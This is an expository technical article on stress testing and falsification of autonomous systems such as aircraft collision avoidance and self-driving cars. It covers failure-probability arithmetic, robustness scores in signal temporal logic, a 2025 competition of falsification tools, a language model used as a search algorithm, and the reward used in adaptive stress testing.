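# Stress testing and falsification of autonomous systems, and their use on language models

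## Why rare failures have to be searched for

Engineers use stress testing and falsification to find failures in autonomous systems, running the system in simulation under conditions chosen to make failures more likely. They use these methods on aircraft collision-avoidance software and self-driving cars, and since 2024 researchers have also tried them on language models. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that this testing often comes late in development, when the common faults are gone and the remaining failures can be extremely rare. A tester who doesn't search for such a failure may wait a very long time to see one.

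### The parts of a test

The *system under test* is the controller, vehicle or model whose failures the tester wants to find. One example is software that tracks aircraft near a passenger jet and instructs the jet's pilot to climb or descend when one comes too close. To test it, engineers simulate two aircraft, their pilots, and sensors that report positions with some error. A *disturbance* is anything outside the system under test that the tester may vary between runs, such as the other pilot's commands or the noise in an altitude reading.

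A *failure* is an outcome that a written test counts as unacceptable. For aircraft the usual one is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and, at the same moment, within 100 feet vertically. Corso and colleagues write the requirement that this never happens as a formula:

$$\Box\,\neg(d_h < 500 \land d_v < 100)$$

Here $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical separation in feet, the box means "at every moment", and $\neg$ means "not". A computer can use a formula like this to check a finished run without a person watching it. A single run that breaks the rule refutes the claim that the system always keeps it.

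The system under test might be the software of a car nearing a pedestrian crossing. The disturbances would be the pedestrian's path, the pedestrian's speed, and errors in the car's sensors, and the failure would be a collision. Whether a collision happens depends on how both the pedestrian and the car move, so the tester has to simulate them together.

A simulated pedestrian can do anything, including sprint into the side of a passing car. To tell plausible behaviour from absurd behaviour, the tester needs a *disturbance model*, a probability distribution that gives how likely each disturbance is in real use. Engineers build it from expert judgement or recorded data, and small mistakes in it can greatly change the estimated probability of a failure. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera gives ten bad readings in a row, and one reading in a hundred is bad. If the errors are independent,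 ten in a row have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, too rare for random testing to find in practice. If low sun causes the errors, so that each bad reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability is about 1 in 260.

A *black-box simulator* lets the tester run and observe the system under test without seeing its inner workings. Some systems are tested this way because their details are secret. For example, a blog post from Stanford AI Lab describes a test of an aircraft system in which the testers could not read the simulator's state and controlled it only through the seed of its random number generator. Other systems are too large to understand from the inside. Even the engineers who trained a neural network with millions of parameters cannot reason through its weights, so in practice it is a black box to them too.

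### What random testing costs

The simplest way to use such a simulator is *direct Monte Carlo*, which means drawing disturbances at random from the disturbance model, running the simulator, and counting the failures. If $N$ runs produce $k$ failures, the estimated failure probability is $k/N$. This estimate is unbiased, but in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) call the method inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare.

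Suppose the true probability of failure, $p$, is 0.0001 per run. The first failure arrives after $1/p$ runs on average, which is 10,000, and a tester who stops at exactly 10,000 still has a 37% chance of having seen none. Measuring $p$ takes far longer than meeting one failure. The number of failures in $N$ runs averages $Np$, and for small $p$ its standard deviation is very nearly $\sqrt{Np}$. The relative error of the estimate is the second quantity divided by the first:

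$$\frac{\sqrt{Np}}{Np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

For an error of 10%, $Np$ must equal 100, so the tester has to collect about a hundred failures. This takes more runs as the system improves and failures become rarer. At $p = 0.0001$ it takes a million runs, which is 116 days on one computer if each run lasts ten seconds. A thousand computers could finish in under three hours, but they would need 116 days for a system that fails once in ten million runs.

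*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the same arithmetic to autonomous cars on real roads, where even more testing is needed. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, and any death would raise the required distance. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until 96 people had died, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. (Ninety-six deaths give a relative error of about 10% by the formula above, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that far to each side.) The fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting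 a death rate 20% below the human one.

Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By the company's own count, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a statistically significant difference. This fits the RAND calculation, because injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths and an 82% gap takes far fewer miles to detect than a 20% gap. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, a French news report of September 2026.

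Random testing finds rare failures slowly because it samples events in proportion to how often they happen. In the million-run example, the system behaves acceptably in about 999,900 runs. Direct Monte Carlo doesn't use those runs to choose what to test next, but a search algorithm does. If two simulated aircraft pass 700 feet apart in one run and five miles apart in another, the closer run is the better place to start, so the algorithm alters that run's disturbances slightly and tries again. The algorithm needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the aircraft or a robustness value computed from the written requirement.

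Without guidance, there are too many possible runs to try. A disturbance in these tests is usually a sequence of events over time. A pedestrian with five options at each of fifty time steps has about 10³⁵ possible walks, and trying them one by one is no more practical than waiting for a failure to come up by chance.

### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals for a search. Let $x$ be a sequence of disturbances, $p(x)$ its probability under the disturbance model, $f(x)$ the simulated outcome, and $\psi$ the set of outcomes that meet the requirement.

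- *Falsification* looks for any failure at all: some $x$ with $f(x) \notin \psi$.
- *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing $x$ with the highest $p(x)$. Adaptive stress testing belongs here.
- *Failure probability estimation* looks for a number, the probability that $f(x) \notin \psi$ when the disturbance model supplies $x$.

Falsification can do without a disturbance model. The other two tasks depend on one, and their answers are only as good as it is.

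An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a car's software encounters a billion pedestrians at crossings and fails only in the following ways.

| What happens | Different sequences | Expected collisions from each | Expected collisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian doubles back twice while the radar cuts out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
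| Low sun hides a pedestrian, with many small variations in timing and path | 400 | 500 | 200,000 |

Falsification may return any of the 402 sequences. It could easily return the one with the radar, since a search that rewards only danger doesn't favour ordinary behaviour. Most-likely failure analysis returns the parked van, which is the most likely single sequence at 2,000 in a billion. Failure probability estimation returns the total probability of failure, which is 202,001 in a billion, or about 1 in 5,000.

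Repairing the radar fault would change almost nothing, and repairing the parked-van fault would remove 1% of the collisions. Nearly all the danger comes from the four hundred low-sun sequences, which are very likely together although no single one is, and both searches for a single failure can miss them. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticizes falsification methods in general, including adaptive stress testing, for tending to settle on the most likely or most severe failure and leaving the rest of the space unexplored.

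One response is to estimate the failure probability from the start. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) builds a model of which inputs fail and how likely they are. The method finds individual failures along the way and can then identify the most likely of them, so one procedure covers all three tasks. This works as long as the model is complete. A procedure that never encountered the low sun would report about 2,000 collisions in a billion, a hundred times too few, and its output would show no sign of the error.

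Finding individual failures takes less computation than estimating the probability of failure, and it remains useful because a failing run shows that the simulated system can fail, regardless of the disturbance model. An engineer can replay the run and look for the cause. The probability of failure matters more to whoever must decide whether the system may enter service, and Corso and colleagues call it important for acceptance and certification. Estimating it with a tolerable amount of computation takes methods such as importance sampling, which makes failures artificially common and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

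### Search and proof

In formal verification, by contrast, engineers describe the system mathematically and use model checking or automated theorem proving to cover every possible execution. This can find a failure if one exists. If none exists, it can prove so, which no search through a black-box simulator can do.

A proof has to cover everything the system could do, so it becomes unmanageable as the system grows. Researchers have verified properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for this. A proof also covers only the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. If that description leaves out the possibility that a pedestrian runs, the car may still hit someone who runs, even though the theorem holds. Proof and search can be combined, with proof used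 for a small, critical component and search for the whole vehicle. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. With direct Monte Carlo, if $N$ random runs pass without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about $3/N$, which is the calculation behind RAND's 275 million miles. A guided search gives no such guarantee, because the algorithm chooses the runs instead of sampling them from the disturbance model. Ten thousand guided runs without a failure might mean that the system is safe, or that the algorithm searched the wrong region. Stanford AI Lab lists how confident testers can be after such a search among the problems that need more work.

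### Language models

Language models raise the same problem at a larger scale. The system under test is the model, a disturbance is a prompt, and a failure might be an answer that gives a poisoner working instructions. Popular models answer billions of prompts a day. At one billion, a failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million happens about 100 times a day, yet a chemist who reads 200 randomly chosen answers every working day would need about 200 years to find one. The models are far too large for formal verification, so testers have to run them and examine the output. Judging the output is also harder than it is for aircraft. A program can subtract two altitudes, but deciding whether chemical instructions would work can take an expert, and few people have the knowledge. A search for failures in a language model therefore often has to limit both the number of runs and the expert time needed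 to judge them.

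## Finding any violation: falsification

Engineers apply falsification, the search for any failure, mainly to *cyber-physical systems*, in which software controls a machine such as a gearbox, a pacemaker or a fighter jet. They need a requirement that a computer can check and a score for every run that passes. They usually get both from *signal temporal logic*, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time.

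### From a requirement to a score

A formula in signal temporal logic combines comparisons, such as "the speed is at most 120", using time windows and words like "and" and "not". The formula is true or false of a given run. It also has a *robustness* for that run, a number that is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if the run broke it. The size of the number is the margin by which the run met or broke the requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the standard rules for calculating robustness, which start from the comparisons and work outwards. In the table below, $\rho(A)$ stands for the robustness of a statement $A$.

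| Statement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | 120 − speed |
| not $A$ | $-\rho(A)$ |
| $A$ and $B$ | the smaller of $\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$ |
| $A$ or $B$ | the larger of $\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$ |
| if $A$ then $B$ | the larger of $-\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$ |
| always $A$, written $G_{[a,b]}A$ | the smallest $\rho(A)$ between times $a$ and $b$ |
| eventually $A$, written $F_{[a,b]}A$ | the largest $\rho(A)$ between times $a$ and $b$ |

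"And" takes the smaller value because a requirement with two parts is as close to failing as its weaker part. "Always" takes the smallest value over time because a single violation breaks the rule. "Eventually" takes the largest value over time because the condition only has to hold once.

The rule against near mid-air collisions shows how the pieces fit. With $d_h$ and $d_v$ again the horizontal and vertical separation in feet, the table turns that rule into

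$$\rho = \min_t \, \max(d_h - 500,\; d_v - 100)$$

Suppose that at the worst moment the aircraft are 300 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically. That is 200 feet below the horizontal limit and 50 feet above the vertical one. The larger of −200 and 50 is 50, so the run passed with 50 feet of vertical separation to spare. Adaptive stress testing guides its search with a similar quantity, the miss distance. A search for failing prompts has no such distance and relies on a judge's score.

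### A car that must stay at or below 120

Researchers have long tried out falsification tools on a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. The tester controls the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. The simulator returns the car's speed, the engine speed and the gear. A requirement known as AT1 limits the speed to 120 during the first 20 seconds:

$$G_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} \le 120), \qquad \rho = 120 - \max_{0 \le t \le 20} \text{speed}(t)$$

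A driver can move the pedals in infinitely many ways, so the tester has to reduce a drive to a short list of numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues set the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments over 50 seconds and the brake at three, and the simulator draws a smooth curve through these *control points*. Each candidate input is ten numbers, and falsifying AT1 means finding ten that push the speed above 120 within the time limit.

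They give two examples, both without braking. With full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20-second window, so the robustness is about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly after the window ends, which the requirement allows. With full throttle at all seven control points, the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the robustness is about −0.2 and the input is a counterexample.

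The difference comes from the fourth control point, at 25 seconds. It lies outside the window, but the throttle curve bends towards it from 16.7 seconds on, so setting it to zero reduces the throttle just before the deadline, which is enough to keep the car from violating AT1. Only drives very close to full throttle with no braking violate AT1, and they occupy a tiny corner of the ten-dimensional space.

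### Why the score is hard to minimise

Falsification is now an optimisation problem in which we search for the input with the lowest robustness and stop as soon as we find one whose robustness is below zero. Robustness rarely decreases smoothly towards the failures. If it did, almost any method would find them.

One reason is that the score of an "always" requirement is a minimum over time, so it depends on the worst moment of the run. A small change in the input can shift that moment from the start of a drive to the end, which abruptly changes the slope of the score. The simulator is also nonlinear, so the score can have several local minima, most of which may be above zero.

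Plateaus in the score are another difficulty. Under AT51, a second requirement for the gearbox, the car must stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Because gears are whole numbers, the score gets stuck at fixed levels such as 0.5, even when a change of input brings the car closer to a forbidden shift.

A requirement that combines signals of different sizes causes the *scale problem*. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) gives a simple example in which the engine must stay at or below 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and the speed at or below 100. The score for "and" is the smaller of the two margins, and engine margins run into the hundreds or thousands while speed margins run into the tens. In one run the search found, the car broke the speed limit after 20 seconds, but the score came entirely from the engine.

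The effect is worse for a requirement with an "if" in it. AT6a states that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. To break it, a driver has to reach 35 in those four seconds while keeping the engine below 3,000 rpm for all 30. Suppose the engine peaks at 4,500 rpm and the early speed at 20. The robustness is the larger of the two margins, 1,500 and 15, so it is 1,500. If the next drive raises the early speed to 34, the search is much closer to meeting one of the two conditions, but the robustness is still 1,500. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would multiply the 1,500 by sixty without changing the car.

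One remedy, from the 2019 paper, is to replace the minimum with a kind of average over the whole run, so that every violation counts. Each evaluation then takes 0.41 milliseconds instead of 0.34, a trivial difference compared with the time a simulation takes. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) avoids comparing the two margins by using an algorithm that works on one part of the requirement at a time, favouring parts on which it has recently made progress.

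### What each kind of search learns from a run

Most falsification tools run the same basic loop, which *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) describes for S-TaLiRo, a widely used toolbox. The tool picks an input at random, simulates the system on it and computes the robustness. If the robustness is zero or less, the tool returns the input as a violation. Otherwise it picks a new input, "hopefully with a smaller robustness", and repeats. The tools differ in how they choose the next input.

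*Random sampling* draws each input independently of earlier results. In these experiments the draws are uniform over the allowed range, not taken from a disturbance model, so the share of draws that fail does not estimate how often the system would fail on a road.

*Simulated annealing* keeps one current input and tries small changes to it. It accepts every change that lowers the robustness, and accepts a change that raises it by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls during the search. An increase of 0.4 has a 67% chance of being accepted at temperature 1 and a 2% chance at temperature 0.1, so the search accepts many increases early on and few later. ATheNA, a tool that takes its automatic score from S-TaLiRo, uses simulated annealing. It also lets an engineer add a hand-written score, and for AT51 its developers used only that score, giving robustness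 a weight of zero.

*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. The model predicts the robustness of any untried input and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The algorithm picks inputs with low predicted robustness or high uncertainty, so that it uses what it has found without ignoring the rest of the space.

All of these methods reduce a drive to a single number, but *learned surrogates* can keep more information. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) explains that Bayesian optimisation approximates the score, whereas tools such as ARIsTEO approximate the system. These tools fit a fast imitation of the car to the recorded pedals and speeds, search the imitation for a violation, and try the result on the original simulator. If the simulator does not reproduce the violation, they use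 the failed attempt as new data to improve the imitation. ARIsTEO is meant for models that take hours for each simulation.

FReaK takes the idea furthest. It describes the car's state with a longer list of derived quantities, chosen so that each step is close to a linear function of the step before. This technique, called *Koopman linearisation*, gives a linear model that approximates the car's nonlinear behaviour. FReaK then computes every state that the linear model can reach, writes the requirement as linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, and passes both to a solver. The solver returns the reachable drive with the lowest robustness, and FReaK simulates that drive with the original car model.

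*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) uses two simpler surrogates, a neural network and a decision tree. The network imitates the system, and the tool searches it for counterexamples with methods developed to fool image classifiers. If a counterexample doesn't cause a violation in the simulator, the tool adds a constraint that excludes it and searches again. Training the network takes a lot of computation. The tree takes less, and it predicts robustness directly by splitting the inputs into ranges. A branch with a negative prediction gives readable conditions for a failure, such as throttle above one value and brake below another.

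*Automata learning* replaces the car with a small state machine. FalCAuN, the tool that uses it, allows only a few pedal settings (throttle 0, 50 or 100, and brake 0 or 325) and sorts the outputs into coarse bands. It builds a table of states and transitions from the runs, checks the table exhaustively against the requirement, and tests any suspected violation in the simulator. The same table can be used to check many requirements, but it omits behaviour between the observed moments, and FalCAuN cannot handle requirements with time windows as short as a twentieth of a second.

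The tool ForeSee addresses the scale problem with *tree search*. Its tree follows the structure of the requirement, with "if" or "and" at the branches and single comparisons at the tips. Monte Carlo tree search chooses a path, an ordinary optimiser tries for a while to violate the comparison at its end, and paths that bring progress get more simulations. Because the optimiser works on one comparison at a time, it never has to weigh a margin in rpm against a margin in speed.

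### The 2025 comparison

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, has a category for falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with seven tools and a random baseline. Each tool tried to violate each requirement in ten runs of at most 1,500 simulations. Teams ran their tools on their own computers and submitted the violating inputs, which an organiser replayed where the validation software allowed it. The main results are how many runs found a violation and how many simulations those runs took on average.

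That average excludes failed runs, so it can make a tool look better than it is. On AT6a, ARIsTEO averaged 24.4 simulations against 74.4 for random sampling, but it succeeded in only five of ten runs, while random sampling succeeded in all ten.

FReaK did best on nearly everything. When the teams could choose the form of the inputs, it found a violation of AT1 in every run, after 4.8 simulations on average. Random sampling failed on AT1 in all ten runs, as did ARIsTEO, ATheNA and the Bayesian optimiser ConBO-LS. ATheNA failed even though its hand-written score for AT1 rewards high throttle and low brake, the inputs that violate the requirement. Its search still has to push several numbers to the edge of their range by small random changes, and 1,500 simulations were not enough. FalCAuN, which has exact full throttle as one of its three settings, succeeded every time, with 448 simulations.

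The organisers declined to name a winner because the tools work differently and some need careful tuning for each problem. Some results also went against the general pattern. On AFC33, a requirement for an engine's fuel controller, ForeSee found a violation with its first simulation in every run, while random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA never found one. No tool found a violation of SB2, a synthetic problem new to the competition.

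ConBO-LS was also at a disadvantage. It had 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together (ten for the gearbox), and it used the first 100 for an initial sample. On requirement CC5 it needed 42.3 simulations on average, so most of its runs ended before Bayesian optimisation began.

### A language model as the search algorithm

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a language model. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, sends the model a prompt containing the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and up to ten recent attempts with their robustness. For each attempt, the prompt also lists the output at several moments and the *critical time*, the moment that determined the robustness. For the near miss on AT1, the critical time is 20 seconds, when the speed is 119.6. The model replies with one new set of input values, the simulator runs it, and this repeats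 until the robustness is negative.

The main tests used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on 21 ARCH-COMP requirements, with ten runs each and a cap of 100 simulations per run to save money. The paper ranked tools by number of successful runs, then by average simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. Among the other tools, FReaK was the best on 20. The table shows four requirements that illustrate the range of results. It gives the average number of simulations over successful runs, and a count of successful runs where some of the ten failed.

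| Requirement | Random sampling | Best 2025 tool | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed at most 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 runs | FReaK, 4.8 | 1.0 |
| AT51: stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 1 of 10 runs | FReaK, 8.7 | 0 of 10 runs |
| NN: a magnet must settle near its target position | 38.6 | FReaK, 2.0 | 1 of 10 runs |
| CC5: gaps in a line of five cars | 28.5 | ARIsTEO, 31.4 | 17.1 |

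On AT1, the language model proposed a drive that violated the requirement before it had seen any results, and it did the same on five other requirements. A numerical optimiser has no information to guide its first run. The GPT-5 models don't expose their full reasoning, but the researchers could read it for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, on AT1: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

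The failure on NN is harder to explain. The cap of 100 simulations put LLM-Falsifier at a disadvantage against tools with 1,500, but random sampling, which needs 38.6 simulations on average, would succeed within 100 in about 93% of runs. LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one run out of ten. The input is a reference position for a magnet, and it is not clear from that name which sequence of positions will stop the magnet from settling. On AT51 the names are clear enough, but the score stays on its plateau and so gives no feedback.

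Some comparisons with random sampling are not based on data. The LLM-Falsifier paper records zero successes for random sampling on four requirements (F16, SC, NNx and a variant of NN), but Khandait and colleagues state that nobody ran random sampling on those four with unconstrained inputs.

Small leads can also be due to chance. If every random draw has the same chance of failing, the standard deviation of the number of draws before the first failure is about equal to the average. An average of 28.5 over ten runs therefore has a standard error of about 9. On CC5, the difference between 17.1 and 28.5 could be luck, and the gap between random sampling and ARIsTEO almost certainly means nothing.

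### What the names contribute

To see which information helped, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave gpt-5-nano, a cheaper model, a series of prompts with increasing detail. The simplest prompt lists numbered inputs and scores. Later versions add the names and the requirement, then the outputs over time, then the critical time. Where some of the ten runs failed, the number of successful runs is given in brackets.

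| Requirement | Numbers only | + names and requirement | + outputs | + critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AT6a | 42.6 (7) | 33.9 (9) | 15.3 | 9.7 |
| CC5 | 12.0 | 59.0 (5) | 49.5 (4) | 29.0 (7) |

On AT1, nearly all the benefit came from the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed". The requirement was supplied along with these names, though, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. On AT6a the names helped only a little, and the recorded outputs mattered more. Anyone can guess that full throttle makes a car fast, but finding how much throttle gains speed while keeping the engine below 3,000 rpm takes trial and error.

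The names made gpt-5-nano do worse on CC5, where the tester drives the first of five cars and the others follow automatically. The requirement links the gap between the first two cars to the gap between the last two. The model succeeded in every run after 12 simulations when given bare numbers, but failed in half of its runs when given names. The most likely explanation is that everyday knowledge about pedals suggests the wrong plan for a disturbance that has to travel down a line of cars.

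Names don't explain every quick success either. On NNx, another requirement for the magnet, gpt-5-nano found a violation on its first attempt in every run, even with the barest prompt, while FReaK had needed 192.3 simulations. Perhaps the numbers a language model tends to write first, such as round values or the ends of a range, happen to violate the requirement. A language model's training data may also include text about the gearbox problems, which have been public for over a decade, and real names would make them easier to recall. The tests don't rule this out, and they would be more convincing on an unpublished system.

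*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives some check on this pattern with a separate tool, GLLMPro, which uses the larger GPT-5 and had up to 1,500 simulations. Its inputs were *stepwise*, meaning that each pedal holds one position for a fixed time and then jumps to another. GLLMPro found a violation of AT1 on the first attempt in all ten runs. On CC5 it succeeded in only seven runs, taking 250.9 simulations on average, while random sampling succeeded in all ten with an average of 37.4. A new reinforcement-learning tool, CRLFal, which rewards the search at each step of a drive, needed only 4.5. So guidance does help on CC5, but a language model's common sense and a single score at the end of the run don't provide the kind needed.

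Running the language model also takes time. Gpt-5-mini took 81.8 seconds per attempt on the gearbox problems, and the whole evaluation cost about $100. If it also took about 80 seconds per attempt on CC5, LLM-Falsifier would be faster than random sampling only when one simulation lasted longer than two minutes. On AT6a, where random sampling needs 74.4 simulations and LLM-Falsifier needs 3.3, that threshold is under four seconds.

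### When random sampling is enough

With free inputs, random sampling found a violation in every run on 12 of the 18 requirements the 2025 competition tested it on. On ten of those, it needed fewer than 80 simulations on average. The average number of simulations needed to find a first failure is again one over the probability of failure, and for many of these requirements that probability is high. For example, AT2 requires the engine to stay below 4,750 rpm for ten seconds, and by one estimate 9% to 18% of inputs violate it. That implies an average of 6 to 11 simulations. Random sampling took 7.6, so even a perfect search could save only six or seven.

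A poorly suited guided search can be slower than random sampling. ATheNA took 220.7 simulations on AT2, about thirty times as many as random sampling, perhaps because small changes to one input explore slowly when violations are common throughout the input space. Guidance helps when the violating region is tiny and the runs give some information about where it is, as in AT1. Random sampling found no violation there in up to 15,000 drives, so the share of drives with a violation is probably below 1 in 5,000, but each drive shows that more throttle means more speed.

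How rare a violation is also depends on how the tester describes the inputs. With free inputs, random sampling found a violation of AT51 in one run of ten. With stepwise inputs, it found one in all ten, after 20.5 simulations on average. An abrupt pedal change evidently makes the gearbox more likely to shift into first and straight out again, which AT51 forbids. For AT52, the same rule for second gear, stepwise inputs raised the average from 4.1 simulations to 74.1.

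This affects the comparison between tools. ForeSee used stepwise inputs in both halves of the competition. Its 15 simulations on AT51 look impressive next to random sampling's one success in ten, but less so next to the 20.5 simulations random sampling needed with stepwise inputs. On AT6a, AT6b and AT6c, which all have the scale problem, ForeSee needed about a third as many simulations as random sampling with stepwise inputs. FReaK, the strongest tool overall, needed 103 stepwise simulations on AT54, the fourth-gear version of the rule, where random sampling needed 47.9. A team with a new system can't know beforehand whether random sampling will work well on it, but can find out with little computation by trying a few hundred random runs.

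If a search finds no violations, the tester wants to know how large an undiscovered region of failures could be. Part-X, an algorithm from the same toolbox as ConBO-LS, estimates the violating share of the input space with a 95% confidence interval. It splits the space into smaller and smaller regions and fits a statistical model in each. The AT2 estimate above came from Part-X. For AT1, Part-X found a violation in every run and estimated the violating share at no more than 0.07%.

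Part-X's interval is much less reliable when violations are very rare or scattered. For AT51 with free inputs, Part-X found no violation and its interval was zero at both ends, although FReaK found violations in all ten of its runs. For CCx, which requires all five cars to keep their distance, the interval was also zero at both ends, even though Part-X itself had found violations in nine of ten runs.

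## Finding the most likely failure: adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the failure that is most likely under the disturbance model. In many settings a search can almost always find some failure, so an engineer learns little from knowing that one exists. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No driving software can avoid every crash of this kind, yet a falsification tool will accept one as a result, since a head-on crash violates the requirement as badly as anything can.

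### The objective and the reward

A simulated run consists of time steps. At step $t$ the simulation is in a state $s_t$, which covers the system under test and everything around it, and the disturbance model gives each possible disturbance $x_t$ a probability $p(x_t \mid s_t)$. The probability of the whole run is the product of these. If $E$ is the set of states that count as failures and the run ends at step $T$, AST looks for

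$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

Lee and colleagues turn this into a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of a task in which an agent makes one choice after another and collects rewards along the way. Here the search chooses the disturbance at each step. *Reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that improve such choices by trial and error, then tries to make the total reward as large as possible. The reward has three parts:

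$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every step before the end} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus of zero or more, and $d$ is the miss distance. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so the reward uses logarithms to turn the product of probabilities into a sum. A run whose logarithms sum to −5 is therefore more likely than one whose logarithms sum to −20.

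Suppose path A ends in a failure and has a total log-probability of −20, which is about 2 chances in a billion. Path B misses failure by $d = 10$ and has a total log-probability of −5, about 1 chance in 150. If $R_E$ is 0, A scores −20 and B scores −15, so the search ranks B higher even though it doesn't end in a failure. If $R_E$ is 100, A scores 80 and B still scores −15, so the search ranks A higher. A outscores B only when $R_E$ is greater than 5.

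The reward ranks every failure above every run without one only if $R_E$ is larger than any advantage such a run can gain by being more probable. All failures get the same bonus, so they are ranked only by log-probability. Severity doesn't affect the reward, so a scraped bumper and a full-speed collision get the same score if they are equally probable.

The paper's derivation goes further than this, but its last step is wrong. It replaces the sum of logarithms with the product of probabilities, inside a bracket that also contains $R_E$ and $-d$, and justifies this by the convexity of the logarithm. The logarithm is concave, and the two expressions are not equal. They can also rank paths differently. With $R_E = 0$, the product version scores A at about 0.000000002 and B at about −9.99, so it ranks A higher, while the actual reward ranks B higher. The conclusion still holds because the logarithm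 is an increasing function, so among failures, which all have the same bonus, the most likely path also has the highest sum of logarithms.

The first version of the reward needed no such condition. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues gave a failure 0 and a miss minus infinity, so a miss could never score higher than a failure. But that reward scores a near miss the same as a miss by ten miles, so the search is little better than random sampling until it finds its first failure. They therefore replaced the infinite penalty with one that shrinks as the aircraft get closer.

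Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, write the reward in another form, which gives 0 for a failure and $-\alpha - \beta f(s)$ for a miss, where $\alpha$ is a large number and $f(s)$ is an optional measure of closeness. With $\beta f(s)$ equal to the miss distance, this is the same reward with $R_E = \alpha$ subtracted from every run. Path A would score −20 and path B −115, and the gap of 95 is unchanged. (Their crosswalk example lists $\alpha$ as −100,000, which the formula would turn into a bonus for missing. The minus sign is evidently a slip.)

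The choice of miss distance also matters. Lee and colleagues use the straight-line distance between two aircraft at their closest point. They describe it as smallest at a near mid-air collision, which is not quite right. If one aircraft passes 110 feet directly above the other, they avoid a near mid-air collision by 10 feet and $d$ is 110. If they pass at the same altitude 510 feet apart, they also avoid it by 10 feet, but $d$ is 510. Robustness would be 10 in both cases. A search that uses the straight-line distance still moves towards collisions, but it undervalues near misses in which the aircraft are at similar altitudes and far apart horizontally.

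### Choosing seeds instead of disturbances

Many simulators don't let the tester read or set their state. For example, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program with hidden internal variables. A search that can't read the state can't easily return to a promising moment and try something else from there.

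They solved this with a *seed-action simulator*. A computer's random number generator calculates its numbers from a starting integer called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. At each time step the search supplies a seed, which the simulator uses to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The simulator then moves forward one step and returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.

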